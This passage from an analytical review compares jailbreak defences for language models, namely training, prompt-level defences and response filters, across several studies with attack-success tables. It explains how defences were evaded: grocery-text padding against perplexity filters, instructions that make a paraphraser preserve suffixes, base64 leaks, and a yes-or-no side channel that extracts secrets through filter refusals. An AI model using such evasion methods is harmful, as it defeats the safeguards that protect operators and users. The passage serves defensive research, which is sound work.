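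- **Failure of definition:** the response is in D\* but not in D̂. The defence was never meant to stop it.
- **Failure of enforcement:** the response is in both sets, but the system releases it anyway.

Safety training and prompt-level defences can fail because their definition of unsafe responses, D̂, is wrong or because they don't fully enforce it. A response filter that checks exactly whether a response y is in D̂ withholds everything in D̂, so it can fail only if the definition is wrong.

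Kim and colleagues made the two sets identical to test enforcement alone. They defined a response as unsafe if it contains "purple" or "Purple", and safe otherwise. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 subjects from sport to fairy tales, and kept 285 of them for testing. One question was which basketball team has purple among its official colours. They then trained three small models (Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama 2) to answer without using the word.

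They tried two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which here used a reward of 5 for an answer without the word and 0 for an answer with it. They then attacked the trained models with GCG, which searched for suffixes that would make the response begin with "Purple". Finally, they retrained the DPO models on questions with such suffixes attached (adversarial training) and searched for new suffixes to use against the retrained models.

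The table shows how often the test responses contained the forbidden word, converted from the paper's defence success rates.

| Model | Training against the word | Ordinary questions | GCG suffixes | New suffixes after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | None | 88.4% | – | – |
| Llama-IT | PPO | 0.0% | 100.0% | – |
| Llama-IT | DPO | 0.0% | 98.9% | – |
| Llama-IT | DPO, then adversarial | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
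| Vicuna | None | 89.1% | – | – |
| Vicuna | PPO | 0.4% | 98.9% | – |
| Vicuna | DPO | 0.0% | 96.5% | – |
| Vicuna | DPO, then adversarial | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 | None | 84.9% | – | – |
| Llama 2 | PPO | 9.1% | 98.2% | – |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 0.0% | 100.0% | – |
| Llama 2 | DPO, then adversarial | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Adversarial training appeared completely successful against the kind of suffixes the models had trained on, but it failed against new ones. It did make successful suffixes harder to find. Before any training, attacking Llama-IT took a 20-token suffix and 100 search steps. After DPO, the attack needed 100 tokens and about 500 steps, and after adversarial training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

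The 92.3% for Llama 2 overstates what an ordinary user could do. The researchers reached it only by removing the conversation template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. A company that hosts a chatbot adds this template itself. With the template in place, they got at best oddly capitalized versions of "purple", such as "PUrPlE", which their definition doesn't count.

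Adversarial training also weakened the models elsewhere. The researchers translated the questions into French and checked the answers for "violet", the French word for purple. DPO had cut Vicuna's failures on these questions to 0.4%, but after adversarial training on the English suffixes, the model failed on 75.4% of them.

### Prompt-level defences for the same word

Kim and colleagues next added three prompt-level defences to the DPO models. None of the defended models used the word on ordinary questions. Each cell shows the attack success rate for the existing GCG suffixes, followed by the rate for the best attack fitted to the defence.

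| Defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.0% → 89.8% | 0.0% → 62.5% | 0.4% → 82.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 100.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 93.3% | 98.2% → 100.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 93.3% | 0.0% → 75.8% |

The attacks fitted to each defense were simple. To defeat paraphrasing, the researchers added an instruction telling the paraphrasing model to repeat the suffix exactly. Against the example refusals on Vicuna, they reran the suffix search with the examples in place. They got past the perplexity filter by putting five copies of a dull passage about a man buying groceries before the question, which lowered the average perplexity below that of any ordinary question.

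An explicit instruction never to output the word did no better. With the instruction in place, existing suffixes succeeded only 13.7% of the time on Llama 2, but new suffixes optimized against it succeeded 99.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded more than 90% of the time against three stand-alone detectors of malicious input, using a search that received each detector's score.

A sliding-window filter would probably block the gibberish in the grocery attack, so an attacker would then need a readable suffix. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop the attack is therefore too broad.

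A response filter for this problem is one line of code that searches for "purple" and "Purple". Against this filter, the success rate is zero for every attack in both tables and any invented later. No experiment is needed to show this, because m(y) = 0 for every unsafe response. The filter satisfies the strong form of premise 4, so it doesn't matter whether the responses look alike.

The filter had a large advantage in this comparison, since it applied the same test used to score the attacks. The Purple Problem shows that training and prompt-level defences can fail to enforce even a perfect definition, but not that response filters work when the definition is imperfect. The filter would release "PUrPlE" and "violet", although an operator who wanted to keep the colour out of a chatbot's answers would object to both.

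### Filters on real benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks also define harm exactly, through the rule or classifier that scores the responses. One test in DecodingTrust, for example, counts a response as toxic if Perspective API, a classifier for toxic language, scores it above 0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same classifier and threshold to filter responses, replacing every response above the threshold with an apology.

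The filter reduced the toxicity rates to zero for all five models, from 41.0% for GPT-4, 47.0% for GPT-3.5, 92.1% for Claude, 80.0% for Llama 2 and 32.0% for Zephyr-7B. It left the models' scores unchanged on 300 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

The same classifier did the filtering and the scoring, so the zeros don't show that Perspective API recognises toxic text. Kim and colleagues themselves argue that a benchmark of this kind tests only enforcement, and that a trivial filter will always win it. The unchanged SQuAD scores are better evidence, because they show that the filter leaves ordinary factual answers alone. But Perspective API classifies toxic language, so it would probably let through politely worded instructions for making a weapon.

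The classifier that scores HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing attacks, did much worse on ordinary answers. It is a Llama 2 13B model trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels. When it filtered Llama 2's SQuAD answers, it rejected 64.3% of them and cut the score from 51.7% to 16.8%. For example, it labelled an answer giving an American footballer's best quarterback rating as harmful.

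HarmBench's developers built the classifier to score responses to harmful requests, so trivia answers are outside its intended use. But most of the text a deployed filter checks is ordinary, and a filter that blocks two thirds of it is useless. The argument for response filters therefore also requires that the filter release harmless responses. Maple and colleagues also report that the model judges in their 2026 benchmark tended to label safe responses as unsafe.

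Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on better definitions instead of new ways to enforce them. They expect a gap in the definition to persist however a developer enforces it. That is probably right for safety training, which uses examples labelled according to the definition. But some prompt-level defences don't use a definition of harmful output. For example, a perplexity filter blocks a gibberish suffix even if the resulting response would be in a form that no response filter could detect.

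### Secrets as known strings

Protecting passwords and access codes comes close to the Purple Problem in practice, because the operator knows exactly which strings must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code into a chatbot's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. An attacking model then tried to extract these secrets.

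Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, was both attacker and target. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, scored each response for leaked text, rewrote the five most successful prompts, and tried new approaches from a list of more than 40. Each complete secret in a response added 0.30 to the score, the chatbot's persona name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt added 0.05.

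Deep and colleagues ran each defence for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if a response scored at least 0.9, which generally meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Blocking known attack phrases, plus a model that screens prompts | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Higher priority for the operator's instructions | 247 |
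| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of the above together | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter blocks any response that contains substrings of the system prompt. In further runs of 500 rounds, neither the filter alone nor the full combination leaked anything. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes add up to 30,000.

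Deep and colleagues give an explanation of the result that is close to premises 2 and 4. The output filter compares the response with fixed strings, so an attack that manipulates the model doesn't change how the filter works. The filter needs only a short list of the secrets, while a prompt filter has to cover every way of asking for them.

However, the score and the filter both look for exact matches with the system prompt, so the zero follows almost automatically. The paper acknowledges that a response would pass the filter and score zero if it gave a token in base64, a common text encoding, or spelled it out one character at a time. The attack also did little to find such leaks, because it kept the highest-scoring prompts and an encoded secret scored zero. The experiment therefore shows that the filter stops verbatim leaks under sustained attack, but it doesn't show how many disguised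 secrets got out.

The other defences also did better together than the table suggests. When Deep and colleagues removed only the output filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. A complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no response contained one in plain text. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

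Secrets are also a clear exception to premise 1. During the experiments, the attacker sometimes learned about a secret from how the model's refusals changed with the question, even though no response contained the secret. An output filter could supply the same kind of signal. Suppose an attacker asks the model to print the token if its first character is in the first half of the alphabet, and to say "hello" otherwise. If a stock refusal comes back, the attacker knows that the filter blocked the response, so the answer was yes. A token of 20 characters drawn from 64 symbols contains 120 bits, so 120 such yes-or-no answers would reveal it.

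### Do harmful responses look alike?

The same harmful instructions can be worded in many ways, so a filter has to judge what the text means. Experiments then have to test whether premises 3 and 4 hold.

Zeng and colleagues tested four defences on two combinations of template and guarded model. The share of successful attacks that remained under each defence is the attack success rate with the defence divided by the rate without it.

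| Defence | What it reads or changes | Original template on GPT-3.5 | AIM role-play on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Defense | Response | 78% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and response | 38% | 38% |
| Self-reminder | Adds text to the prompt | 40% | 43% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Response | 14% | 8% |

The shares are similar across each row, as expected for the two response-level filters if the argument is right. But the self-reminder's shares are just as similar, even though it acts on the prompt. Both attacks are handwritten templates that instruct the model to comply, so they may be too similar to reveal a difference between the two kinds of defence.

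The share of successful attacks that AutoDefense missed varied more in the paper's other tests, from 6% for DeepInception on GPT-3.5 to 24% for the original template on Mixtral. The filter still removed at least three quarters of the successes in each of the four tests. The guarded model accounts for some of this variation, since AutoDefense missed only 14% when the original template was used on GPT-3.5.

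Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator's labels for the new versions matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful. Four models that researchers use as safety judges were less consistent.

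| Judge | Missed: original | Missed: list | Missed: news | Missed: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges missed many more harmful responses in story form. They also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so they seem to be more lenient towards stories in general, and a stricter threshold for stories might recover some of the misses. Llama Guard 3 was slightly stricter on stories, which shows that sensitivity to style depends on the judge. With only 50 harmful responses, a single response changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so only the larger changes are informative.

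The stories in this test came from a rewriting model rather than an attack. But role-play was PAIR's most successful style of persuasion, and a prompt that asks for a scene about an old painter will usually get one. GCG leaves the request unchanged, so it is more likely to get plain instructions. A filter like the HarmBench classifier could therefore miss more of PAIR's successes than GCG's, even without reading the prompts.

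The JB template in Wit and Pang's experiment had a similar effect through layout, because it made the model refuse first and comply afterwards. Maple and colleagues had difficulty even scoring attacks. They implemented twelve but excluded the one that works through deceptive framing of content from their quantitative results, because of a limitation in their evaluator.

### How well do judges recognise harm?

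*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results on how well automated judges recognize harmful responses. The researchers collected responses from four open-weight models under five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and had people label 6,642 of them. They compared four automated judges with the human labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. For plain harmful requests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

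The paper also tested whether a different threshold would help, by measuring the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. This probability is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge reached 0.64 for responses to GCG, but only 0.48 for responses to a version of GCG that trains on a judge's verdicts. Both values are too close to guessing for any threshold to make a useful filter, and the difference between the two attacks counts against premise 3.

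*A Coin Flip for Safety* is better evidence that judges mistake harmless responses for harmful ones than that they miss harmful ones. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easiest to classify, and any harmful responses that the first judge had missed. Accuracy of 50% on a balanced set also doesn't reveal the miss rate, since a judge that flagged everything would score 50% and miss nothing. The results therefore don't mean that a deployed filter would miss half of all harmful responses.

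Timm and colleagues compared their leaderboard's automated evaluator with human labels and found that it missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. The evaluator had to decide whether an answer was specific enough to be useful, which is harder than spotting a dangerous subject. A filter with a broader rule might therefore miss fewer jailbreaks.

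The argument can fail if a filter's miss rate varies by subject, even if the method of attack has no effect on how a response is written. If a filter had the same miss rates as this evaluator, an attack with 80% of its successes in biology and 20% in cybersecurity would get about 29% of them past the filter. With the proportions reversed, about 16% would get through.

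## Prompt and response filters measured side by side on fixed attacks

A filter's miss rate can depend on the subject, so a fair comparison of prompt and response filters needs to test both on the same harmful requests. To do this, Xin and colleagues merged five collections of harmful requests, dropped near-duplicates and kept 417 requests in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over recent decades.

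Ten attacks turned the harmful requests into jailbreaks, including PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, DeepInception, CodeChameleon and Adaptive, which combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search. ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request, for example by misspelling words or translating part of it, and then hides it in a task such as completing code or filling in a table. DrAttack splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, AdvPrompter trains a model to write readable suffixes, and Crescendo works towards the request over several turns. The researchers did not test plain GCG. The guarded models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open-weight models. GPT-4 judged the responses.

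Six filters examined the prompts, and five of them also examined the responses. The output filters received the response without the prompt, so they are strictly response-level filters. The table shows how the six filters handled requests with no jailbreak and how long they took per sample.

| Filter | Designed for | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
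| OpenAI Moderation API | Prompts and responses | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | Prompts and responses | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | Prompts | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | Prompts | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | Prompts | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 with a yes-or-no question | Any text | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged at least 94% of the jailbreak prompts in nearly every test. But it also flagged every harmless request, even with its threshold set at a probability of 0.99, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless requests. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. That standard doesn't account for false alarms, so PromptGuard alone almost meets it, and a filter that blocked everything would too.

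The other false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, since the harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones. They also apply only to prompts. A filter might flag harmless responses more or less often than harmless prompts, even at the same setting.

GradSafe can't examine responses. PromptGuard and InjecGuard learned to recognise attacks in prompts, so their results on responses are little evidence of how well response filtering works. That leaves the OpenAI Moderation API, Llama Guard and o3 for comparing prompt filtering with response filtering.

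### Why filters flag more prompts than responses

When PAIR attacked Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard flagged 75% of the prompts and 6% of the responses. The OpenAI Moderation API flagged 59% and 2%, and o3 flagged 89% and 43%. These figures seem to contradict the case for response filters.

However, PAIR succeeded on only 25% of the requests. Many of the other responses were presumably refusals, which a response filter doesn't need to block. A prompt filter's score still counts the prompts it flags in those failed attempts. Llama Guard flagged 75 of every 100 prompts, and at most 25 of those can have led to a harmful response, so at least 50 would have failed anyway.

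Xin and colleagues' detection rate counts blocking an attack that would have failed anyway the same as blocking one that would have succeeded. Blocking an attack that would have failed may alert the operator to misuse, but it doesn't lower the attack success rate.

Many of the prompts were also easy to recognise. One PAIR prompt against GPT-4o poses as a request from a journalist and then openly asks for a social media campaign that ridicules overweight people. The role-play got past GPT-4o, but the OpenAI Moderation API caught it. PAIR's search scored only GPT-4o's responses, so it did not reward prompts for hiding their subject from a filter. A test with fixed attacks therefore favours prompt filters, and scores can change a great deal once the attack can retry against the filter.

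### How many successful attacks does a filter catch?

The detection rates in the paper's main tables cover all responses, but they still put limits on the share of successful attacks that a filter caught. Let s be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, and d the share of responses that the filter flags. At most s of the responses can be both harmful and flagged. Only 1 − s are failures, so at least d − (1 − s) of the flagged responses must be successes. Therefore

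max(0, d − (1 − s)) / s ≤ share of successes caught ≤ min(d, s) / s

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, s = 0.94 and d = 0.76 with Llama Guard. The lower limit is 0.70/0.94, or 74%, and the upper limit is 0.76/0.94, or 81%. The next table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Guarded model | Attack | Attack success | Responses flagged by Llama Guard | Successes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 94% | 76% | 74–81% |
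| Llama 2 7B | PAIR | 25% | 6% | 0–24% |
| Llama 2 7B | ReNeLLM | 69% | 85% | 78–100% |
| GPT-4o | PAIR | 54% | 25% | 0–46% |
| GPT-4o | CodeChameleon | 71% | 85% | 79–100% |

Refusals only partly explain why Llama Guard flagged 6% of Llama 2's responses to PAIR. It would have flagged about 20% if it had caught successful attacks at the same rate as on Mistral, but it missed at least three quarters of those on Llama 2.

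Xin and colleagues observe that when attacks on the two Llama models succeed, the prompts and responses tend to be stealthier. A model with more safety training may give a milder or vaguer answer, which is harder to recognise as harmful. GPT-4, as the judge, may also have misclassified a few harmless answers as successes, and these would make up a larger share of 25 successes than of 94. But neither explanation can depend only on which model is guarded, because Llama Guard caught at least 78% of ReNeLLM's successes on the same Llama 2.

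The same limits cast doubt on Xin and colleagues' conclusion that Crescendo's final harmful output remains detectable despite the attack's gradual approach. Crescendo succeeded on 43% of the requests against GPT-4o, and Llama Guard flagged 11% of the responses, so it caught at most 26% of the successes. Only o3, which flagged 39% of the responses, could have caught most of them. Llama Guard did far better on inputs, flagging 95%.

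### Successful attacks on Mistral-7B

For Mistral-7B, the researchers also counted successful and failed attacks separately, so limits are unnecessary. The next table shows how many attacks per 100 requests still succeed with Llama Guard at each position. The prompts and responses are the same in every column.

| Attack | No filter | Filter on prompts | Filter on responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
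| Adaptive | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 42 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| ReNeLLM | 84 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 89 | 27 | 13 | 9 |
| PAIR | 94 | 11 | 20 | 7 |
| TAP | 98 | 12 | 29 | 8 |

These figures need some care because the paper appears to contain misprints. Its charts for PAIR and AutoDAN seem to swap the counts of missed successes and correctly released failures, so the table above switches them back. The table omits DrAttack and DeepInception because the paper's charts and tables are inconsistent for those attacks. The paper's main table reports that the OpenAI Moderation API flagged 78% of Mistral's responses to PAIR, but the separate counts give 35%, which is much closer to the 30% and 32% for Vicuna and Qwen2.5.

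Filtering responses worked much better than filtering prompts against CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request. Llama Guard missed 18 of the 42 successful prompts but only one of the responses. The attack has to make the request unreadable to get past a prompt filter, but the answers were apparently in plain language. Filtering responses also worked better against ReNeLLM and AutoDAN.

The prompt filter did better than the response filter against PAIR and TAP, which counts against the argument that response filters suit these attacks. TAP's prompts are fluent enough to evade a perplexity filter, but Llama Guard, which classifies text by its meaning, flagged 88% of the successful ones and only 70% of the responses they produced.

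Comparing TAP with Adaptive is also a fairly good test of whether a filter detects harmful responses equally well across attacks. Both attacks succeeded on nearly all of the 417 requests, so their successful responses cover almost the same subjects. Llama Guard missed 30% of TAP's harmful responses but only 1% of Adaptive's. The difference must come mainly from how the responses are written, or from the judge counting milder answers as successes for TAP.

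Eiras and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, the version Xin and colleagues link to, was no more likely to pass harmful text when it was written as a story, so TAP's frequent requests for stories or articles may not explain the difference. Perhaps TAP's role-play leads to vaguer answers, while Adaptive's template produces direct instructions, but the published counts aren't enough to tell.

An attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the defence. Of these six attacks, AutoDAN works best when Llama Guard filters prompts, succeeding on 27% of requests, and TAP works best when Llama Guard filters responses, succeeding on 29%. Filtering prompts and filtering responses are therefore about equally strong against the best of these attacks.

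Running Llama Guard on both the prompt and the response reduces the best attack's success rate to 9%. An attack that evades it on the prompt is more likely than average to evade it on the response too. TAP gets past both checks on 8% of requests, compared with about 4% if the checks were independent.

The OpenAI Moderation API shows the same pattern with higher miss rates. It missed 93% of CodeChameleon's successful jailbreaks when filtering prompts and 31% when filtering responses. For TAP, it missed 29% when filtering prompts and 65% when filtering responses. The best attack succeeded on 53% of requests with prompt filtering and 64% with response filtering.

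The o3 model did much better at filtering both prompts and responses. For each of the six attacks, it let through at most 2 successes per 100 requests when it read the prompts, and at most 4 when it read the responses. But it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, or about $9,600 a day for a service with a million requests a day. It was also strict, flagging 43% of Llama 2's responses to PAIR, while GPT-4 counted only 25% as successes. The extra flags may include partly harmful answers, as well as refusals and safe answers.

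### One classifier in two positions

Luo and Han provide a second comparison in CASCADE. They tested filters on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 with 100 harmful requests and five attacks that had worked well on undefended models. DSN finds a suffix much as GCG does but is also designed to suppress refusals. A hand-written template forbids the model from using common refusal words. SequentialBreak places the harmful request among a series of other prompts, such as a bank of questions or the scenes of a game. The other two attacks are Adaptive and ReNeLLM.

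WildGuard, a trained classifier with 7 billion parameters, ran both before and after the model. When placed after the model, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are exchange classifiers, meaning they read the prompt and response together. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna, averaged over multiple runs. In each run, the attack tries all its variants once, which takes between one attempt (Adaptive) and 20 (ReNeLLM).

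| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2 | WildGuard on prompts | WildGuard on exchanges | Llama Guard 3 on exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 79.3% | 0.7% | 36.3% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Adaptive | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Refusal suppression | 74.2% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| SequentialBreak | 51.7% | 51.7% | 24.8% | 6.8% | 15.5% | 35.3% |
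| ReNeLLM | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 16.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all DSN attacks but did not reduce the success of any other attack. Adaptive also contains an odd suffix, but it puts the suffix after a long readable template, which probably lowers the average perplexity enough to pass the filter. The small rises in success for ReNeLLM and refusal suppression reflect variation between runs.

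ReNeLLM has 20 attempts per run and needs only one to work, so the 64.0% success rate does not mean that every prompt passed. When Luo and Han combined the perplexity filter with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's successor to PromptGuard, the success rate fell to 42.8%. Each filter therefore probably stops some attempts that the other lets through, but neither stops enough of them alone.

WildGuard did better on prompts than on exchanges against four of the five attacks. The exception was ReNeLLM, which was also the most successful attack against the prompt version. An attacker who knew these results could succeed 25.0% of the time with ReNeLLM against WildGuard on prompts, but only 15.5% of the time with SequentialBreak against WildGuard on exchanges. On GPT-3.5, the corresponding figures were 37.3% and 30.3%. Checking exchanges was therefore better in the worst case, although Luo and Han found a larger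 average reduction in attack success over the five attacks when WildGuard checked prompts (79.9%, compared with 70.8%).

The prompt version's average may be better partly because it is stricter. Luo and Han gave the system ordinary instructions and measured how often a judging model preferred its answers over a reference model's. WildGuard lowered this score by 9.6% when filtering prompts and by 6.8% when filtering exchanges. Llama Guard 3 lowered it by only 4.1%. The perplexity filter lowered it by 8.9%, even though that filter stopped only one attack.

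On GPT-3.5, Llama Guard 3 cut Adaptive's success rate from 92.7% to 1.4%, but SequentialBreak's only from 86.3% to 74.3%. The harmless answers surrounding the harmful part of a SequentialBreak response may have misled the filter, much as JB's opening refusal seems to have misled AutoDefense. But Llama Guard 3 also read the attacker's prompt, which could have misled it directly. Results from a classifier that reads both prompt and response can't separate these two explanations, so they test response filtering less cleanly than Xin and colleagues' experiment does.

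Adding text to the prompt reduced attack success much less than filtering prompts or responses did. A self-reminder lowered DSN's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 88.0% to 2.7%, but lowered SequentialBreak's only from 86.3% to 77.1%. Even the best combination of added texts reduced attack success by only 30.5% on average.

Luo and Han also tried combinations of filters on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful requests. The first runs Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt. The second runs Prompt Guard 2 and an OpenAI safety classifier on the prompt, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the exchange.

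| Guarded model | Defence | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 7.5% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Prompt filters only | 0.5% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Prompt filters and exchange classifiers | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 99.5% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Prompt filters only | 14.0% | 57.0% | 1.2% |
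| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Prompt filters and exchange classifiers | 13.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% |

Adding classifiers that check the whole exchange stopped most of the ReNeLLM attacks that the prompt filters missed, but almost no additional SequentialBreak attacks. It also increased false refusals about sixfold on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous. The combinations use different prompt filters, which may explain part of the difference.

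### How much the miss rate varies between attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of jailbreak guardrails, also places the same filters before and after the model. Luo and Han cite it as further evidence that no single defence is best, after tests of nine attacks and nine guardrails. Its main measure, the "pass guardrail rate", is hard to compare across the two positions because before the model it counts every prompt that the filter passes, even if the model then refuses, while after the model it counts only harmful responses that the filter passes.

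Suppose a prompt filter passes 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts and the paint chatbot refuses 30 of those 40. The filter's pass rate is 40%, although only ten attacks succeed. If a response filter releases ten harmful responses, the same number of attacks succeed, but its pass rate is 10%. Pass rate therefore makes response filters look better, whereas Xin and colleagues' detection rate makes them look worse.

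Unlike the other two studies, *SoK* also lets the filters after the model see the prompt, and it runs three of its attacks, including TAP, from scratch against each filter. Its results for those three attacks therefore reflect both the filter's position and the attack's adjustment to the filter.

The share of an attack's success that remains after filtering is a fairer measure of variation. The next table gives each filter's lowest and highest shares, calculated from the Mistral-7B results in Xin and colleagues and the Vicuna-7B results in Luo and Han.

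| Filter | What it reads | Guarded model | Lowest share remaining | Highest share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | Vicuna | 1% (DSN) | 100% (four attacks) |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Prompt | Mistral | 0% (Adaptive) | 93% (CodeChameleon) |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Response | Mistral | 5% (Adaptive) | 65% (TAP) |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | Mistral | 0% (Adaptive) | 43% (CodeChameleon) |
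| Llama Guard | Response | Mistral | 1% (Adaptive) | 30% (TAP) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt and response | Vicuna | 2% (two attacks) | 68% (SequentialBreak) |
| WildGuard | Prompt | Vicuna | 0% (Adaptive) | 42% (ReNeLLM) |
| WildGuard | Prompt and response | Vicuna | 6% (refusal suppression) | 30% (SequentialBreak) |

The OpenAI Moderation API, Llama Guard on Mistral and WildGuard were each tested on both prompts and responses. For all three, the highest share was 12 to 28 percentage points lower on responses. This supports a modest version of the argument for response filters, that a classifier's performance depends less on the attack when it checks responses instead of prompts. o3 did not show this effect, with highest shares of about 2% on prompts and 4% on responses.

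The share of successful attacks that a response filter caught depended on the attack. Llama Guard's miss rate on responses was about 30 times higher for TAP than for Adaptive. The choice of filter mattered more than whether it checked prompts or responses. Moving the OpenAI Moderation API from prompts to responses lowered the worst miss rate from 93% to 65%, while replacing it with Llama Guard on prompts lowered the rate to 43%.

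## What happens when the attacker can try again

A defence can look strong against fixed prompts because each attack gets only one chance. Bayoumi and colleagues tested defences against both fixed prompts and a language model that had up to ten attempts at each harmful request.

The guarded models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the 300 requests came from HarmBench. The researchers had first tried two other collections, but the undefended models gave harmful answers to only 0.7% and 2.2% of those prompts, so a defence would have had almost nothing to prevent.

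In the adaptive test, Mistral-7B wrote the prompts, following PAIR's method in a single conversation per request. It received only the defended system's final output, which was a refusal whenever the system blocked a response. The run ended at the first success. The researchers had to tell Mistral-7B that the response itself must contain the harmful content. Without this instruction, its prompts drifted towards easier goals, such as getting a rebuttal of a position instead of an argument for it.

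The researchers' own "layered" defence works in three steps:

1. It puts delimiters around the user's message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, as spotlighting does.
2. It adds a safety reminder after the message.
3. It applies the response-level check described earlier, in which the guarded model rereads its own answer in a fresh context. If the model finds harm, the user gets a refusal.

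An earlier version of the defence changed only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers dropped the classifier and applied the defence to every prompt.

The table shows attack success rates. A dash means that the researchers tested the defence only with fixed prompts.

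| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 31.3% | – | 13.7% | – |
| Pretending to delete the message, then repeating it | 34.0% | – | 12.3% | – |
| Pretending the task is complete, then repeating it | 36.7% | – | 16.3% | – |
| The same, through a fake assistant turn | 38.0% | – | 15.0% | – |
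| Telling the model to ignore directives in the message | 24.0% | – | 14.3% | – |
| Earlier version with the risk classifier | 26.3% | – | 14.7% | – |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate in every column, but its rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama when the attacker had ten attempts. Nasr et al. and Kim et al. had already shown that such large rises are common when attackers adapt.

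Fixed prompts also gave a misleading comparison on Llama, where spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good but the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting about twice as often. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily argue a model out of treating a message as data than out of a safety obligation. That is a guess, and on Qwen the two defences did about equally well under both tests. Attacks on Llama succeeded 11.7% of the time against the layered defence and 16.3% against the simple self-reminder, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

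### How much the response check contributed

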